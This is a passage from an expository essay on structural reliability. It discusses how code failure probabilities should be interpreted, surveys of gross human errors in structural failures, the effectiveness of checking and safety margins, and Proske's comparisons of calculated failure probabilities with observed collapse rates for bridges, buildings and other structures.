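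The JCSS calls it "out of the question" in structural design to read Pf as a predicted frequency, though that is the most natural reading, because it requires an unchanging world and a great deal of evidence about every distribution. Under that reading, if N similar structures each fail with probability p a year, about p × T × N of them should fail in T years. The committee does accept a conditional reading, in which a structure has a certain failure probability given a set of statistical models. In the preface to its Probabilistic Model Code, the JCSS explains that observed frequencies suit dice and card games, and that its own probabilities are at best "best estimates" of frequencies, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

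That leaves two serious readings. On the formal reading, Pf is only a score in an agreed procedure, and its absolute value has no meaning. The JCSS concludes that a code with larger standard deviations and a correspondingly higher target probability would be "fully equivalent". In the worked example, if the committee keeps normal variables but raises the load's coefficient of variation from 0.20 to 0.25, the average β of the three old designs falls to 3.11 and the target probability rises to about 9 in 10,000, but the required ratio is still 1.99.

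Under the formal reading, an engineer can conclude that a new design is about as reliable as the accepted ones, or that one member in a building is weaker than the rest. Ditlevsen and Madsen describe the results of a codified calculation in much this way, as indicators of a "reliability ordering" with limited power to predict. The engineer cannot use Pf to predict how many buildings will fail, or multiply it by the cost of a collapse to decide how much to spend on safety. Nor can the engineer use the formal reading to decide whether the new, more variable material needs a ratio of 2.44 or 3.65, because each answer is correct under its own rules and there are no accepted designs in that material for comparison.

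Even a pure ranking depends on the method of calculation. Sorensen and Enevoldsen (1993), in *Sensitivity Weaknesses in Application of Some Statistical Distributions in 1st-Order Reliability Methods*, found examples in which the calculated β rises when the analyst increases a variable's standard deviation without changing its mean. A design could then move up the ranking because engineers had become less certain about it. Sorensen and Enevoldsen expect this to be rare in practice, and rarer still with second-order methods or exact calculations.

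The JCSS finds the formal reading hard to maintain, because analysts want to update their distributions with new data and use them to weigh costs. It recommends the Bayesian reading, in which Pf expresses a degree of belief. The practical reason, according to Vrouwenvelder (2014) in *Reliability based structural design*, is that the calculation is meant for making decisions, which have to account for both random variation and ignorance. Degrees of belief let the engineer combine both in one probability.

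The boundary between random variation and ignorance depends partly on the analyst. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Before a column is cast, its strength is largely random. Once the column is standing, its strength is a fixed number that engineers could learn more about by drilling out a sample. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two kinds often occur together. Wind is random, for instance, but they note that its statistical model is based on limited records and improves as engineers collect more.

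On the Bayesian reading, Pf can therefore change while the structure stays the same. Suppose an old building has an estimated mean resistance of 2, with a coefficient of variation of 0.20 because the records are poor. With normal variables, β is 2.24 and the failure probability is 127 in 10,000. Tests then lower the estimated mean to 1.9 but reduce the coefficient of variation to 0.10. The building now appears weaker than first estimated, yet β rises to 3.26 and the failure probability falls to about 6 in 10,000. Vrouwenvelder shows a similar effect for a steel structure in which an inspector measures a crack. β rises at first because the uncertainty is smaller, and later drops below its original path because the crack was worse than expected.

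An engineer who holds the Bayesian reading may therefore update Pf after an inspection and use it to compare the cost of a repair with the risk of leaving the structure alone. This requires the engineer's beliefs to be at least roughly right. The JCSS claims only that careful probabilities will be correct on average over many decisions, if the judgements in them are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. It suggests that calibrating to common practice may be an adequate way to achieve this.

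The three-design example gives a reason to doubt that suggestion. The normal and lognormal committees both matched common practice, yet their target probabilities differed by a factor of three, so the two targets can't both be right on average. Calibration determines how strong the buildings will be without determining how likely they are to fail. The JCSS also prefers the more pessimistic of two equally good distributions, which makes a systematic bias more likely. The same problem affects cost calculations. Ditlevsen and Madsen recognise that if different models are to produce the same dimensions, code writers have to choose the cost they assign to a failure to suit the model.

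A Bayesian can at least test some of the beliefs. Ditlevsen and Madsen recommend building the calculation from parts that engineers can check separately, such as the distribution of a material's strength, because whole structures fail too rarely to check the result directly. The only way they can suggest to test the resulting ranking of structures is to lower the required reliability gradually until failures happen often enough to count, a policy that no code committee could easily defend to the public.

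For the new material, checking the strength distribution alone would help considerably. A normal distribution with a coefficient of variation of 0.20 implies that about one specimen in 2,300 has less than a third of the average strength, while a lognormal distribution implies about one in 40 million. By the rule of three, testing 7,000 specimens and finding none that weak would count against the normal model at the 95 per cent level, and so against the ratio of 3.65 derived from it. A manufacturer could test that many specimens, whereas 7,000 observations of a 50-year load at one site would take 350,000 years.

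## Gross errors and their share of structural failures

Testing thousands of specimens of a new material won't show whether a builder will make a gross error, such as leaving out half of the material. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to find out how many failures these errors cause, mostly by collecting accounts of failures and sorting them by cause.

### The main surveys

Matousek and Schneider (1976), in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, studied 800 cases of damage to structures. For 723 of them, they recorded how the people involved had dealt with whatever set off the damage, such as an unusual load. In 26 per cent of these cases, nobody had considered it. People had considered it incorrectly in another 26 per cent and insufficiently in 16 per cent. In 22 per cent, someone had recognised the danger and accepted the risk, and in the remaining 10 per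 cent the researchers couldn't tell. Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007) reproduce many of the study's results in *Design of Safe Timber Structures*.

About half of the 800 cases were minor, with damage costing less than 20,000 Swiss francs. Only 384 concerned load-bearing structures, and about 110 of those (29 per cent) involved collapse. Where the researchers knew the timing, 58 per cent of the damage occurred or came to light during construction. A β of 3.8 over 50 years applies to the finished building, so a large part of the survey falls outside its scope.

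Walker's *Study and Analysis of the First 120 Failure Cases* (1981) examined whether higher safety factors could have prevented the failures, a question closer to a code committee's interests. Frühwald and colleagues list his results.

| Prime cause | Share of cases | Could higher safety factors have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged loads or behaviour of the structure | 36% | No |
| Poor erection procedure | 13% | No |
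| Breach of contract documents or instructions | 9% | No |
| Misjudged loads or behaviour of connections | 7% | No |
| Serious mistakes in calculations and drawings | 7% | No |
| Unforeseeable misuse, sabotage, natural catastrophe or deterioration | 7% | No |
| Inadequate information in contract documents | 4% | No |
| Excessive reliance on accurate construction | 2% | No |
| Other | 5% | No |
| Deficient materials and workmanship | 4% | Yes |
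| Inaccurate assumptions about supports, hinges and the like | 3% | Yes |
| Foreseeable deterioration | 3% | Yes |
| Unfavourable variation or combination of loads | 0% | Yes |

Walker attributed no failures to an unfavourable load (last row), even though unfavourable loads are half of what the calculation of β covers.

Ellingwood (1987), in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, reviewed the work on errors and concluded that they cause most failures and most of the associated costs. He also compiled surveys by the phase in which the error occurred, a list that Frühwald and colleagues extend. The share for planning and design ranges from 19 to 55 per cent, and for construction from 22 to 53 per cent. Some of the spread arises because two surveys counted several errors in one failure, so their percentages add up to more than 100. The surveys may also overlap, since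 Melchers and colleagues, who have their own row in the list, also presented Walker's findings.

In *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures*, Frühwald and colleagues collected 127 failures, mainly from Scandinavia, Germany and the United States. About half came directly from investigators and the rest from books, journals and student theses. They included only failures that endangered lives or could have, and assigned each to one or more of nine causes. Weak or missing strength design accounted for 41.5 per cent, poor erection for 14.1 per cent, alterations on site for 12.5 per cent and neglect of environmental effects such as moisture for 11.4 per cent. Designers caused about half of the failures and site workers about a quarter, while wood quality and production together caused only about 11 per cent.

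Surveys of steel structures are harder to compare with these. Oehme and Vogt investigated about 600 failures of steel buildings, bridges, masts and cranes, but grouped them largely by mechanism, such as vibration, buckling, fatigue and corrosion. A beam may buckle because of a gross error or an exceptional load, so a breakdown by mechanism can't give the share of failures caused by gross errors.

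### Where the figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from

Engineers often say that gross errors cause 80 to 90 per cent of failures. Love, Lopez and colleagues (2011), in *What Goes up, Shouldn't Come down*, attribute the figure to Matousek and Schneider, but the results that Frühwald and colleagues reproduce from Matousek and Schneider's survey contain no such total. In those results, people ignored or misjudged the danger in 68 per cent of cases. One way to reach 90 is to add the 22 per cent in which someone had accepted the risk, but accepting a risk isn't necessarily an error, since every code committee does it when setting a target.

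Walker's table has a total of 90 per cent, which is the share of failures that Walker thought higher safety factors would not have prevented. Frühwald and colleagues describe all of it as gross human error, but it includes 7 per cent for sabotage, natural catastrophe and similar causes, and 5 per cent for "others". Without these two rows, the total is 78 per cent.

*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), a review from Delft University of Technology, reports that several studies attribute 60 to 90 per cent of failures to errors. This range is a safer summary than a single figure, because the surveys agree that errors are behind most recorded failures, but the exact share depends heavily on how each researcher sorted the cases.

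### Which failures get recorded

None of these collections is a random sample. Frühwald and colleagues warn that people involved in a failure often have a strong interest in concealing the facts, which would make errors look rarer than they are. They also describe a selection effect that could make errors look more common than they are. For the snowy winter of 2005–2006, they found press and internet reports of about 50 failures in Germany and Austria but could not obtain any investigations. They believe that nobody investigated some of these failures because the heavy snow seemed a sufficient explanation. A survey that relies on investigations would therefore leave out failures in which an extreme load is the most plausible cause.

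The effect can be large. Suppose that errors cause 60 of every 100 failures and extreme loads cause 40. If investigators write up 80 per cent of the first group, where there is someone to sue, and 20 per cent of the second, the survey will contain 48 failures due to error and 8 due to loads. It will put the share of errors at 86 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

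Eldukair and Ayyub's survey of about 600 failures in the American magazine Engineering News Record suggests how much a source can skew failure statistics. Reinforced concrete was involved in 86 per cent of the cases and timber in only 3 per cent, although American builders use a great deal of timber. Frühwald and colleagues suspect that many timber buildings never appear in such a magazine because no engineer designed them.

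Hindsight causes a different problem. *Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures* scored 23 major accidents against a list of possible contributing conditions, ranked them by "inevitability", and found that human error was the dominant reason for failure. But an assessor who knows that a bridge fell will look for a mistake and usually find one. A similar search of standing bridges would find mistakes too, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much a given mistake contributed to a collapse.

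Some roofs have collapsed under so little load that chance variation in snow or timber is not a serious explanation. Two main trusses of the Ballerup Arena, a cycling track in Denmark, fell in January 2003 with no snow on the roof. Investigators found multiple errors in the structural analysis and judged the minor defects in the timber irrelevant. In the same winter, four trusses of an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, collapsed two weeks after the hall opened, under a quarter of the snow load in the Finnish code. The failure began in a joint where only 7 of 33 dowels were in place.

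The cause is less clear for the ice rink roof in Bad Reichenhall, Germany, which collapsed in the winter of 2005–2006 and killed several people. Frühwald and colleagues list an unsuitable glue, years of leaks, errors in the structural calculation and a high snow load. Researchers whose survey allows one primary cause per failure have to choose among these.

### Error and ignorance

The surveys also use different definitions of error. Kaminetzky, an American author on structural failures, concluded that all failures are human errors, and divided them into ignorance, carelessness and greed. With a definition that broad, the share of failures attributed to error is almost bound to be 100 per cent.

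Some failures result from gaps in one engineer's knowledge, and others from gaps in the whole profession's. In the 1970s, several steel box-girder bridges around the world collapsed because their compressed plates buckled. Researchers then studied the problem and wrote new design guidelines. If an engineer made the same mistake today, a colleague could catch it. Before the research, a colleague checking the design would have had the same gap in knowledge and might have approved it.

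Most recorded failures seem to be of a kind a colleague could catch. Ren and colleagues quote a British inquiry, the Bragg Report, which hardly ever found that a failure resulted from "a problem beyond the scope of current technology". This is reassuring for ordinary buildings, where the profession has long experience. For a new type of structure, unknown problems may cause a larger share of failures, and a survey of past failures can't measure that share.

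Ren and colleagues also object to the category because, they argue, most investigators stop once they have found a "design error" or "construction error" and never ask why the mistake made sense to the person who made it. They consider this one reason the reported shares are so high. Atkinson (1999), in *The role of human error in construction defects*, similarly looks for managerial causes behind defects that others blame on individuals.

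Ren (2024), in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, studied the conditions in which people work. She ran two surveys in the Dutch construction sector. The first identified the most important factors for each type of design and construction task. In the second, experts answered calibration questions that tested their judgment, then estimated how much these factors change the probability of an error. She then used the estimates in a reliability calculation for a simple floor slab. This approach treats the frequency of error as something a company can influence, whereas knowing what share of past failures came from error gives a company little to act on.

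### Adding errors to the calculation

With p as the probability of an uncorrected gross error, the earlier formula for the total failure probability becomes

total Pf = (1 − p) × Pf(no error) + p × Pf(error)

Suppose that one building in 100 contains such an error, and that 5 per cent of those buildings fail within 50 years. Both figures are invented. The other 99 meet CEN's target of β = 3.8, so their failure probability is about 7.2 in 100,000. Then

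total Pf = 0.99 × 0.000072 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00057

or about 5.7 in 10,000. That is eight times the code's figure, and errors account for 87 per cent of it, in line with the surveys.

Suppose a committee raises the target from 3.8 to 4.3, CEN's minimum for grandstands and concert halls. The failure probability of the sound buildings falls by a factor of more than eight, but if the 5 per cent stays the same, the total falls only to 5.1 in 10,000, a reduction of 11 per cent. Even if the sound buildings never failed, the reduction would be only about 13 per cent.

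Errors would account for the same share of failures if one building in 1,000 had an error and half of those buildings failed, or if one in 20 had an error and 1 per cent of those failed. Surveys of failures can't distinguish between these cases, because they leave out the faulty buildings that are still standing.

Ditlevsen (1980), in *Formal and real structural safety*, distinguished between the safety that engineers calculate and the safety a structure has once gross errors are included. Some of his colleagues wanted to combine the two by adjusting the calculated probability with graded judgements about error. Ditlevsen rejected this in *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983) and argued that engineers should express safety as two numbers, the theoretical failure probability without gross errors and a measure of how prone the structure is to failure because of them. He proposed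 treating these as independent variables when optimising a design.

If the probability of failure were given as a single total, a designer could compensate on paper for careless supervision by using thicker beams. Stating the probability of failure from gross errors separately from the probability of failure from ordinary variation in loads and strength keeps the carelessness visible. The drawback is that engineers have agreed methods for calculating the probability from ordinary variation but no comparable methods for gross errors.

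### Whether larger margins absorb errors

The 11 per cent holds only if raising β leaves the 5 per cent unchanged. Many engineers would dispute that, since a stronger building can survive mistakes that would bring down a weaker one. If raising β halved the 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the total would fall to 2.6 in 10,000, a reduction of 55 per cent, and larger margins would be a good defence against error.

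The worked example can be used to test this. Raising β from 3.8 to 4.3 requires increasing the mean resistance by 10 per cent, from 2.10 to 2.32 times the mean load. The test assumes that an error removes a fixed share of the mean resistance and leaves the coefficients of variation unchanged.

| Strength lost to the error | Failure probability, designed for β = 3.8 | Failure probability, designed for β = 4.3 | Reduction |
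|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.06% | 0.009% | 85% |
| One-third | 5% | 1.6% | 69% |
| Half | 41% | 25% | 40% |
| Seven-tenths | 96% | 93% | 4% |

Extra strength protects very well against small errors but hardly at all against severe ones. An error that removes a third of the strength gives the 5 per cent assumed above. If all errors were of that size, raising β to 4.3 would reduce the total failure probability by 71 per cent, more than the optimists' 55 per cent.

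But 5 per cent could also be an average over very different errors. If one error in 20 were certain to bring the building down and the other 19 were harmless, the average would be the same, but 10 per cent more strength would prevent none of the failures due to error, and the reduction would be back to 11 per cent. The dispute is therefore mostly about how severe gross errors are.

Some errors don't reduce strength in the way the table assumes. According to Ren and colleagues, Andrzej Nowak, who calibrated the American bridge code, proposed four ways to include an error in a reliability model. The error may change the distribution of a quantity already in the model, add a new quantity, alter the limit state or add a new limit state. A margin on bending strength helps if the steel is weaker than specified, but it does little for a frame that topples during construction because nobody installed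 the temporary bracing. Frühwald and colleagues describe missing temporary bracing as a common cause of steel failures.

The recorded collapses mostly support the pessimists. The engineer of the Hotel New World in Singapore, which collapsed in 1986 and killed 33 people, had left the building's own weight out of his calculation. At the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two walkways fell in 1981 and killed 113 people, the connection as originally designed could carry only 60 per cent of the load the building code required. A change during construction then doubled the load on it, leaving it with about 30 per cent of the required capacity, so another 10 per cent of strength would have made no practical difference.

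Walker similarly judged that higher safety factors could have helped in only 10 per cent of the cases he coded. Ren and colleagues quote the Canadian researcher D. E. Allen, who considered safety factors helpful but "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error".

All of this evidence comes from structures that failed. If existing margins absorb most errors, the buildings they saved are still in use and don't appear in the surveys. The surveys include only the errors that were too severe for the margin. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis had 24 gusset plates (the plates that join its steel members) of only half the required thickness. According to Love and colleagues, it stayed in use through a modification and growing traffic before it collapsed. A survey of failures taken a year earlier would have missed the error because the margin was still absorbing it.

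A modest increase in β would probably have prevented few of the recorded collapses. The margins that codes already require may still prevent many others, so the evidence does not show that codes could safely reduce them. Estimating how many collapses these margins prevent would require checking for gross errors in a random sample of buildings that have not collapsed.

### Why codes rely on checking

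Code writers leave gross errors to checking, supervision and inspection partly because of cost. A higher partial factor adds material to every building, including the 99 in 100 without an error, while a check adds material only where it finds a mistake. Another reason is that nobody knows p or the severity of errors well enough to calculate a factor for them. Ren and colleagues also point out that a partial factor does not affect how often people make mistakes.

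The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as European codes were arriving, warned that too much attention to safety factors "disguises the real risk of failure". They thought adjusting the factors mainly affects serviceability and economy, while gross error is the greatest danger to the public.

Many engineers add robustness, meaning that local damage should not bring down a disproportionate part of the structure. In *Discussion on Safety of Structures, and a New Approach to Robustness*, Desai recounts A. W. Beeby's view that safety factors, robustness and the avoidance of mistakes are three independent requirements. In *The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability*, Bea (1994) similarly recommends combining external verification to find errors in ships and offshore platforms with damage-tolerant structures to survive the errors it misses. Robustness is also a kind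 of margin, but it can help even when the designer doesn't know which member will fail.

The effectiveness of checking is less certain than its place in the codes suggests. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, surveyed three forms of checking: designers checking their own work, independent engineers checking a design in detail, and an overview check of the whole design. They proposed a mathematical model for each, to examine the effects of error size, the time available and the checker's experience. They believed that adequate checking could have averted many failures, but had limited data for testing the models and called their results preliminary.

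Love and colleagues cite a 1997 work by Schneider for actual detection rates. Rigorous design checks can find 32 per cent of errors, and an independent third party can find as many as 55 per cent. In the example with p = 0.01, finding 32 per cent of errors reduces the total failure probability by 28 per cent, and finding 55 per cent reduces it by 48 per cent. Both reductions are larger than the one from raising β to 4.3 if extra strength doesn't absorb errors. If it does, raising β reduces the failure probability slightly more than even the independent check.

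These figures rest on the assumption that all errors are equally easy to find. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building, and their results suggest that checking is better at finding large errors than small ones. They divided the work into small tasks, such as looking up a requirement or calculating a formula, and gave each task a probability of error and a distribution for the error's size. A check compared the result with a range that the checker would consider realistic. If the result fell outside the range, the simulated designer tried again, but a value that was still wrong after two attempts stayed in the design.

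Without any check, 78 per cent of the simulated designs had the right amount of reinforcement at the top of the beam. Self-checking raised this to 85 per cent, and a supervisor's check raised it to 89 per cent. The supervisor's check reduced the share of faulty designs by only about a quarter, from 15 to 11 per cent, but it removed almost all of the dangerous ones, which had far too little steel. For an experienced designer, supervision reduced the failure probability from 5.2 to 1.0 in 1,000 for a single beam, and from 1.1 to 0.3 in 1,000 for a beam in a frame. The designer's experience made much less difference than supervision did.

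De Haan and colleagues stress that the probabilities are useful only for comparison with one another, because the error rates behind them are subjective. The benefit of supervision also comes partly from defining it as a check against a realistic range, which will catch large errors. A real supervisor may miss them because he or she is in a hurry or trusts a familiar colleague.

*Errors in Structural Engineering* (1988), a literature review, found that engineers are very interested in controls when the person who makes an error bears its full financial cost. When the profession shares the cost, they become less interested and start to ask what level of failure society will tolerate.

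Adding checks helps only if the new ones can find errors that the others miss. *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability* treats checking as a series of trials, each with some chance of finding the error, and describes the usual assumption that the trials are independent as restrictive. If two independent checkers each find 55 per cent of errors, together they find about 80 per cent. If both learned the same wrong rule or use the same faulty software, the second may find nothing that the first missed, leaving the total at 55 per cent.

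## Calculated probabilities compared with observed collapse rates

An observed failure rate measures how often structures fail. It is the number of failures in a stock of structures divided by the structure-years observed, so a survey of failures alone isn't enough to calculate it. Dirk Proske, an engineer at Bern University of Applied Sciences, has compared observed rates with calculated failure probabilities for several types of structure. For most types, the two differ by a factor of about three or less.

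This match is some evidence that the calculation is accurate. But Proske mostly used calculations that other engineers had published for particular structures, and the targets in the codes fit the record less well. Large errors that happen to offset one another could also produce a match.

### A common annual basis

CEN's best-known target, a β of 3.8, corresponds to about 72 failures in a million over 50 years, or 1.4 in a million a year. *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) puts the worldwide collapse rate of buildings, leaving out earthquakes and floods, at 3.3 in a million a year, which is more than twice the target. Collapse rates are usually annual, and comparing this one directly with the 50-year figure would wrongly suggest that buildings are about 20 times safer than the code requires.

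Dividing the 50-year probability by 50 gives a reasonable annual rate here, even if failures in different years depend on one another. *Reliability-based verification of limit states for geotechnical structures* (van den Eijnden, Knuuti and colleagues, 2024), a guideline from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the extreme case in which nothing varies with time, so every structure that is too weak fails in its first year. Even then, the average annual rate across a stock of buildings of all ages is about one-fiftieth of the 50-year probability.

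The result also depends on the choice of target. The JCSS target for ordinary buildings is about 10 in a million a year, three times the observed rate, so the same buildings collapse more often than CEN's target allows but less often than the JCSS's does. Neither comparison is a reliable test of a code, because the worldwide rate includes developing countries where Proske and Schmid found high collapse rates.

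### Eight types of structure

Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, compared the median calculated failure probability with the median observed collapse rate for each type of structure. The ratios below come from his figures.

| Type | Estimated world stock | Calculated, per 100,000 a year | Observed, per 100,000 a year | Calculated ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 5.25 million | 20 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
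| Dams | 950,000 | 34.6 | 30.2 | 1.1 |
| Tunnels | 125,000 | 53 | 21.5 | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | 65 million | 135 | 81.4 | 1.7 |
| Buildings (without earthquakes) | 2 billion | 1.06 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| Stadiums | 5,000 | 28 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Wind turbines | 450,000 | 12.3 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power plants | 600 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 0.9 |

The calculated failure probability is higher than the observed collapse rate for every type of structure in Proske's comparison except nuclear power plants. He concludes that the typical ratio of calculated to observed values is about 2 and that structures are on average safer than calculated. He reports a ratio of 2.50 for stadiums, but his figures give 8.5.

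Medians are a poor basis for that conclusion. The expected number of collapses in a stock of structures is the sum of their individual failure probabilities, so it depends on the mean. The three old designs in the worked example had failure probabilities of 147, 20 and 3 in 100,000. Their median is 20 and their mean is 57, so an engineer who used the median would expect only about a third as many failures as one who used the mean.

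For tunnels the difference is much larger. Spyridis and Proske (2021), in *Revised Comparison of Tunnel Collapse Frequencies and Tunnel Failure Probabilities*, collected 321 collapses and 31 probabilistic calculations. The mean calculated probability was about 100 times the observed rate, whereas Proske's later comparison of medians gives a ratio of 2.5. The number of tunnels is also uncertain. Spyridis and Proske thought that the world has about 125,000 but used 50,000 to calculate the collapse rate, which makes the rate 2.5 times as high as it would be with 125,000. Since 92 per cent of the collapses happened during construction, the rate for finished tunnels is far lower than the overall rate.

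The calculations for buildings vary even more. The 21 papers that Proske and Schmid used give values from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹ per year, though some may cover longer periods. One entry, from a 1982 paper by Ellingwood and Galambos, ranges from about 690 to 3,500 in a million, which matches the probabilities for β values of 3.2 and 2.7. These look like the 50-year indices of the American calibration, and if so, the annual figures would be 50 times lower. The collection also includes the simulation by de Haan and colleagues, who had warned that their probabilities were useful only for comparison with one another.

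The ratio of 3.2 for buildings applies only when earthquakes and floods are excluded. Proske and Schmid estimate that including them would multiply the observed rate by 3 to 20, bringing it to between 10 and 66 in a million a year. (They print an upper value of 700 in a million, about ten times what their factor gives.) The median of all their calculated probabilities, which include earthquakes, is 600 in a million, or 9 to 60 times the adjusted rate.

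### Bridges

The data for bridges are better. Proske's *Versagenshäufigkeit und Versagenswahrscheinlichkeit von Brücken*, a paper for a bridge symposium in Dresden, brings together 14 studies of bridge collapses. It defines a collapse as the loss of all or a substantial part of a bridge, so that the structure no longer holds its parts in place.

Most of the records that begin in the 19th century show more than 100 collapses per 100,000 bridges a year. For about 1950 to 2010, most studies found between 1 and 30 per 100,000, largely from American data. Four studies found less than 1 per 100,000, but Proske suspects that three of them missed many collapses. If the fourth, which covers all British data, is right, Swiss bridges collapse almost ten times as often as British ones. Proske suggests that avalanches, rockfalls and flash floods might explain the difference.

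These rates are well above the usual target for new structures, which Proske gives as 1 in a million a year. The median in his 2023 table, 11.7 in 100,000, is more than 100 times that target. The good match for bridges in the table is possible only because the calculated median is also high, at 200 times the target.

Proske brings the target closer to observed collapse rates by letting it rise with a bridge's age. His curve comes from SIA 269, the Swiss standard for assessing existing structures, and starts at 1 in a million. He assumes that the average bridge is about 50 years old, which puts most of the collapse rates since 1950 within the target.

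This step has two problems. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues explain that codes can allow a higher failure probability in an old structure because strengthening it costs more than adding strength to a new one. A more lenient target set for this reason is not evidence that old bridges are more likely to fail. Collapses also appear roughly independent of a bridge's age in Proske's own data, although he cautions that he did not adjust for the age of the stock. He acknowledges that if the target is constant, the observed rate exceeds it.

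Proske then adds an estimated 30 per cent to the target probability to cover human error and the combined effect of several possible failure modes. These additions would account for less than a quarter of all failures, whereas the surveys of failures attribute 60 to 90 per cent to error alone. The figures differ partly because Proske sorts collapses by the load that caused them, so a bridge whose designer ignored the river counts as a flood failure in his data but could count as a design error in a survey.

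### Hazards, missing reports and rare events

Floods are the main cause of bridge collapses in all the studies that Proske compared. The usual mechanism is scour, in which fast water washes away the soil under a foundation. A calculation for a girder under traffic doesn't include scour.

Counting only collapses from ordinary overload makes the comparison fairer. Proske assumes that these make up about 10 per cent of collapses in three of the European data sets. Three of his data points then come close to 1 in a million a year. Proske (2019), in *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges*, therefore reports that the record meets the constant target for dead and traffic loads. But if the same 10 per cent applied to the median of 117 in a million, the result would still be about 12 times the target.

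A single flood can also distort a collapse rate. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a study of 503 American bridge failures, of which 112 occurred in 1993, 75 of them caused by floods. In Germany, the flood of July 2021 brought down at least 62 bridges. A record that includes such a year will have a much higher rate than one that ends the year before.

Hazards can grow after a bridge is finished. When the Rhine-Main-Danube Canal opened in 1992, engineers checked 120 bridges over the Main for ship impact and judged that 55 would not withstand it. The bridges had not changed, and the danger existed even if none of them collapsed, so an observed collapse rate would not have reflected it.

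The comparison is harder still because calculations usually concern single members, while observed rates count collapses. Proske notes that for some systems the probability of a local failure differs from that of a collapse by more than a factor of ten. Collapses are rarer than member failures where neighbouring members take over the load, but a building has many members, so its collapse rate can still exceed the failure probability of a single member. Suppose a building has 100 critical members, each with a failure probability of 1.4 in a million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one member fails is about 140 in a million a year. If one in ten of those failures led to a collapse, the building's collapse rate would be 14 in a million a year, ten times the figure for a member.

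Countries also define bridges differently. German rules include any crossing with a clear span of at least 2 metres, while the American minimum is about 6 metres. Some failures never reach a database, and Spyridis and Proske write that contractors and owners rarely report tunnel failures to the public.

Some types of structure have very few collapses to count. Proske's figures imply about 600 bridge collapses a year worldwide but only one stadium collapse every six years. At that rate, a given decade has a 19 per cent chance of no stadium collapses and a 9 per cent chance of four or more. Ten years of perfect reporting would therefore provide little evidence about whether the calculated value for stadiums is right.

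### Hidden safety

Gross errors and omitted hazards make the observed rate higher than the calculated one, while hidden safety makes it lower. Hidden safety is the strength that conservative design models and choices give a real structure but that the calculation omits. Proske prefers the term "implicit safety" and uses it more broadly, to include the effect of quality requirements.

van Den Eijnden and colleagues list several sources. Engineers may use an elastic analysis, which is simpler than a plastic one but gives less credit for the way a structure redistributes load after part of it yields. They often assume very unfavourable patterns of snow, wind or crowds. They may treat a joint as a hinge although the surrounding material partly holds it in place. For steel, they normally count the strength up to the point of yielding and ignore the additional strength before the metal breaks.

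Other reserves come from the way people design and build. An engineer often sizes a whole beam for its most heavily loaded section, leaving the rest stronger than necessary. Limits on sagging may require a deeper beam than safety does. Designers of retaining walls choose anchors that can take over the load if a neighbouring anchor fails. Builders round dimensions up, and manufacturers aim above the required quality so that their products pass acceptance tests.

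As a result, van Den Eijnden and colleagues write, observed failure rates generally appear small compared with model estimates once gross errors are excluded. This is a general judgement, and they give no measured ratio. Because their claim excludes gross errors, it is compatible with a total collapse rate above the code's target.

### Why agreement would not validate the calculation

CEN and several textbooks reject comparisons between calculated probabilities and collapse rates. Proske replies that the Eurocode allows engineers to base design values on either experience or a probability calculation. He argues that if the two methods are equivalent, the calculated probability must be connected to reality.

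The normal and lognormal committees are a counterexample, since they agreed on the required strength but not on the failure probability.

Even a perfect match between the rates could come from offsetting biases. Take 100,000 buildings designed for a β of 3.8, of which the calculation expects 7.2 to fail in 50 years. Suppose that hidden safety reduces the failures among sound buildings to 0.7 and gross errors add 6.5. The total is again 7.2, although the calculation is ten times too high for sound buildings and leaves out the cause of 90 per cent of the failures. (The split is invented.)

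The calculated and observed numbers would no longer match if the committee changed the target. With a β of 4.3, the calculated number of failures would be 0.85. If the errors are too severe for the extra strength to help, the actual number would fall only to about 6.6, almost eight times the calculated one.

A different split would also fit the record. If hidden safety only halved the failures among sound buildings, to 3.6, and errors added another 3.6, the total would still be 7.2. Raising β to 4.3 would then reduce the real total by 44 per cent instead of 9. A committee that knew only the total couldn't tell whether a higher target was worth its cost.

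Spyridis and Proske recognise influences in both directions, which they write "almost cancel each other out" for bridges, dams and nuclear plants. In his symposium paper, Proske suggests a possible reason. With so many omitted factors, he writes, the central limit theorem may apply and their combined effect may be normally distributed with a mean near zero. The theorem can justify the normal shape, but not a mean near zero. If most of the factors made structures safer than calculated, their combined effect would too.

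The observed collapse rate can also change over time, or differ between countries, while the target β stays about the same. Proske estimates that the collapse rate of bridges falls by a factor of 4.7 per century, although he thinks the safety level intended by the standards has probably changed only slightly. He also reports that the rate at which road bridges collapse under traffic differs significantly between Italy and the rest of Europe, and he suspects poor maintenance rather than different standards. In tunnelling, British tunnellers and insurers introduced a code of practice for risk management in 2003 after a series of major collapses, and Spyridis and Proske describe a consensus that it made the work safer.

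A better test would measure each bias separately. Investigators could count the failures of structures without gross errors, and engineers could load existing structures to measure how much stronger they are than the design models assume. Proske notes that load tests can reveal this extra strength. Both methods have limits, since investigators disagree about what counts as a gross error and owners are unlikely to let engineers load a bridge to failure.

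### Losing hidden safety through better models

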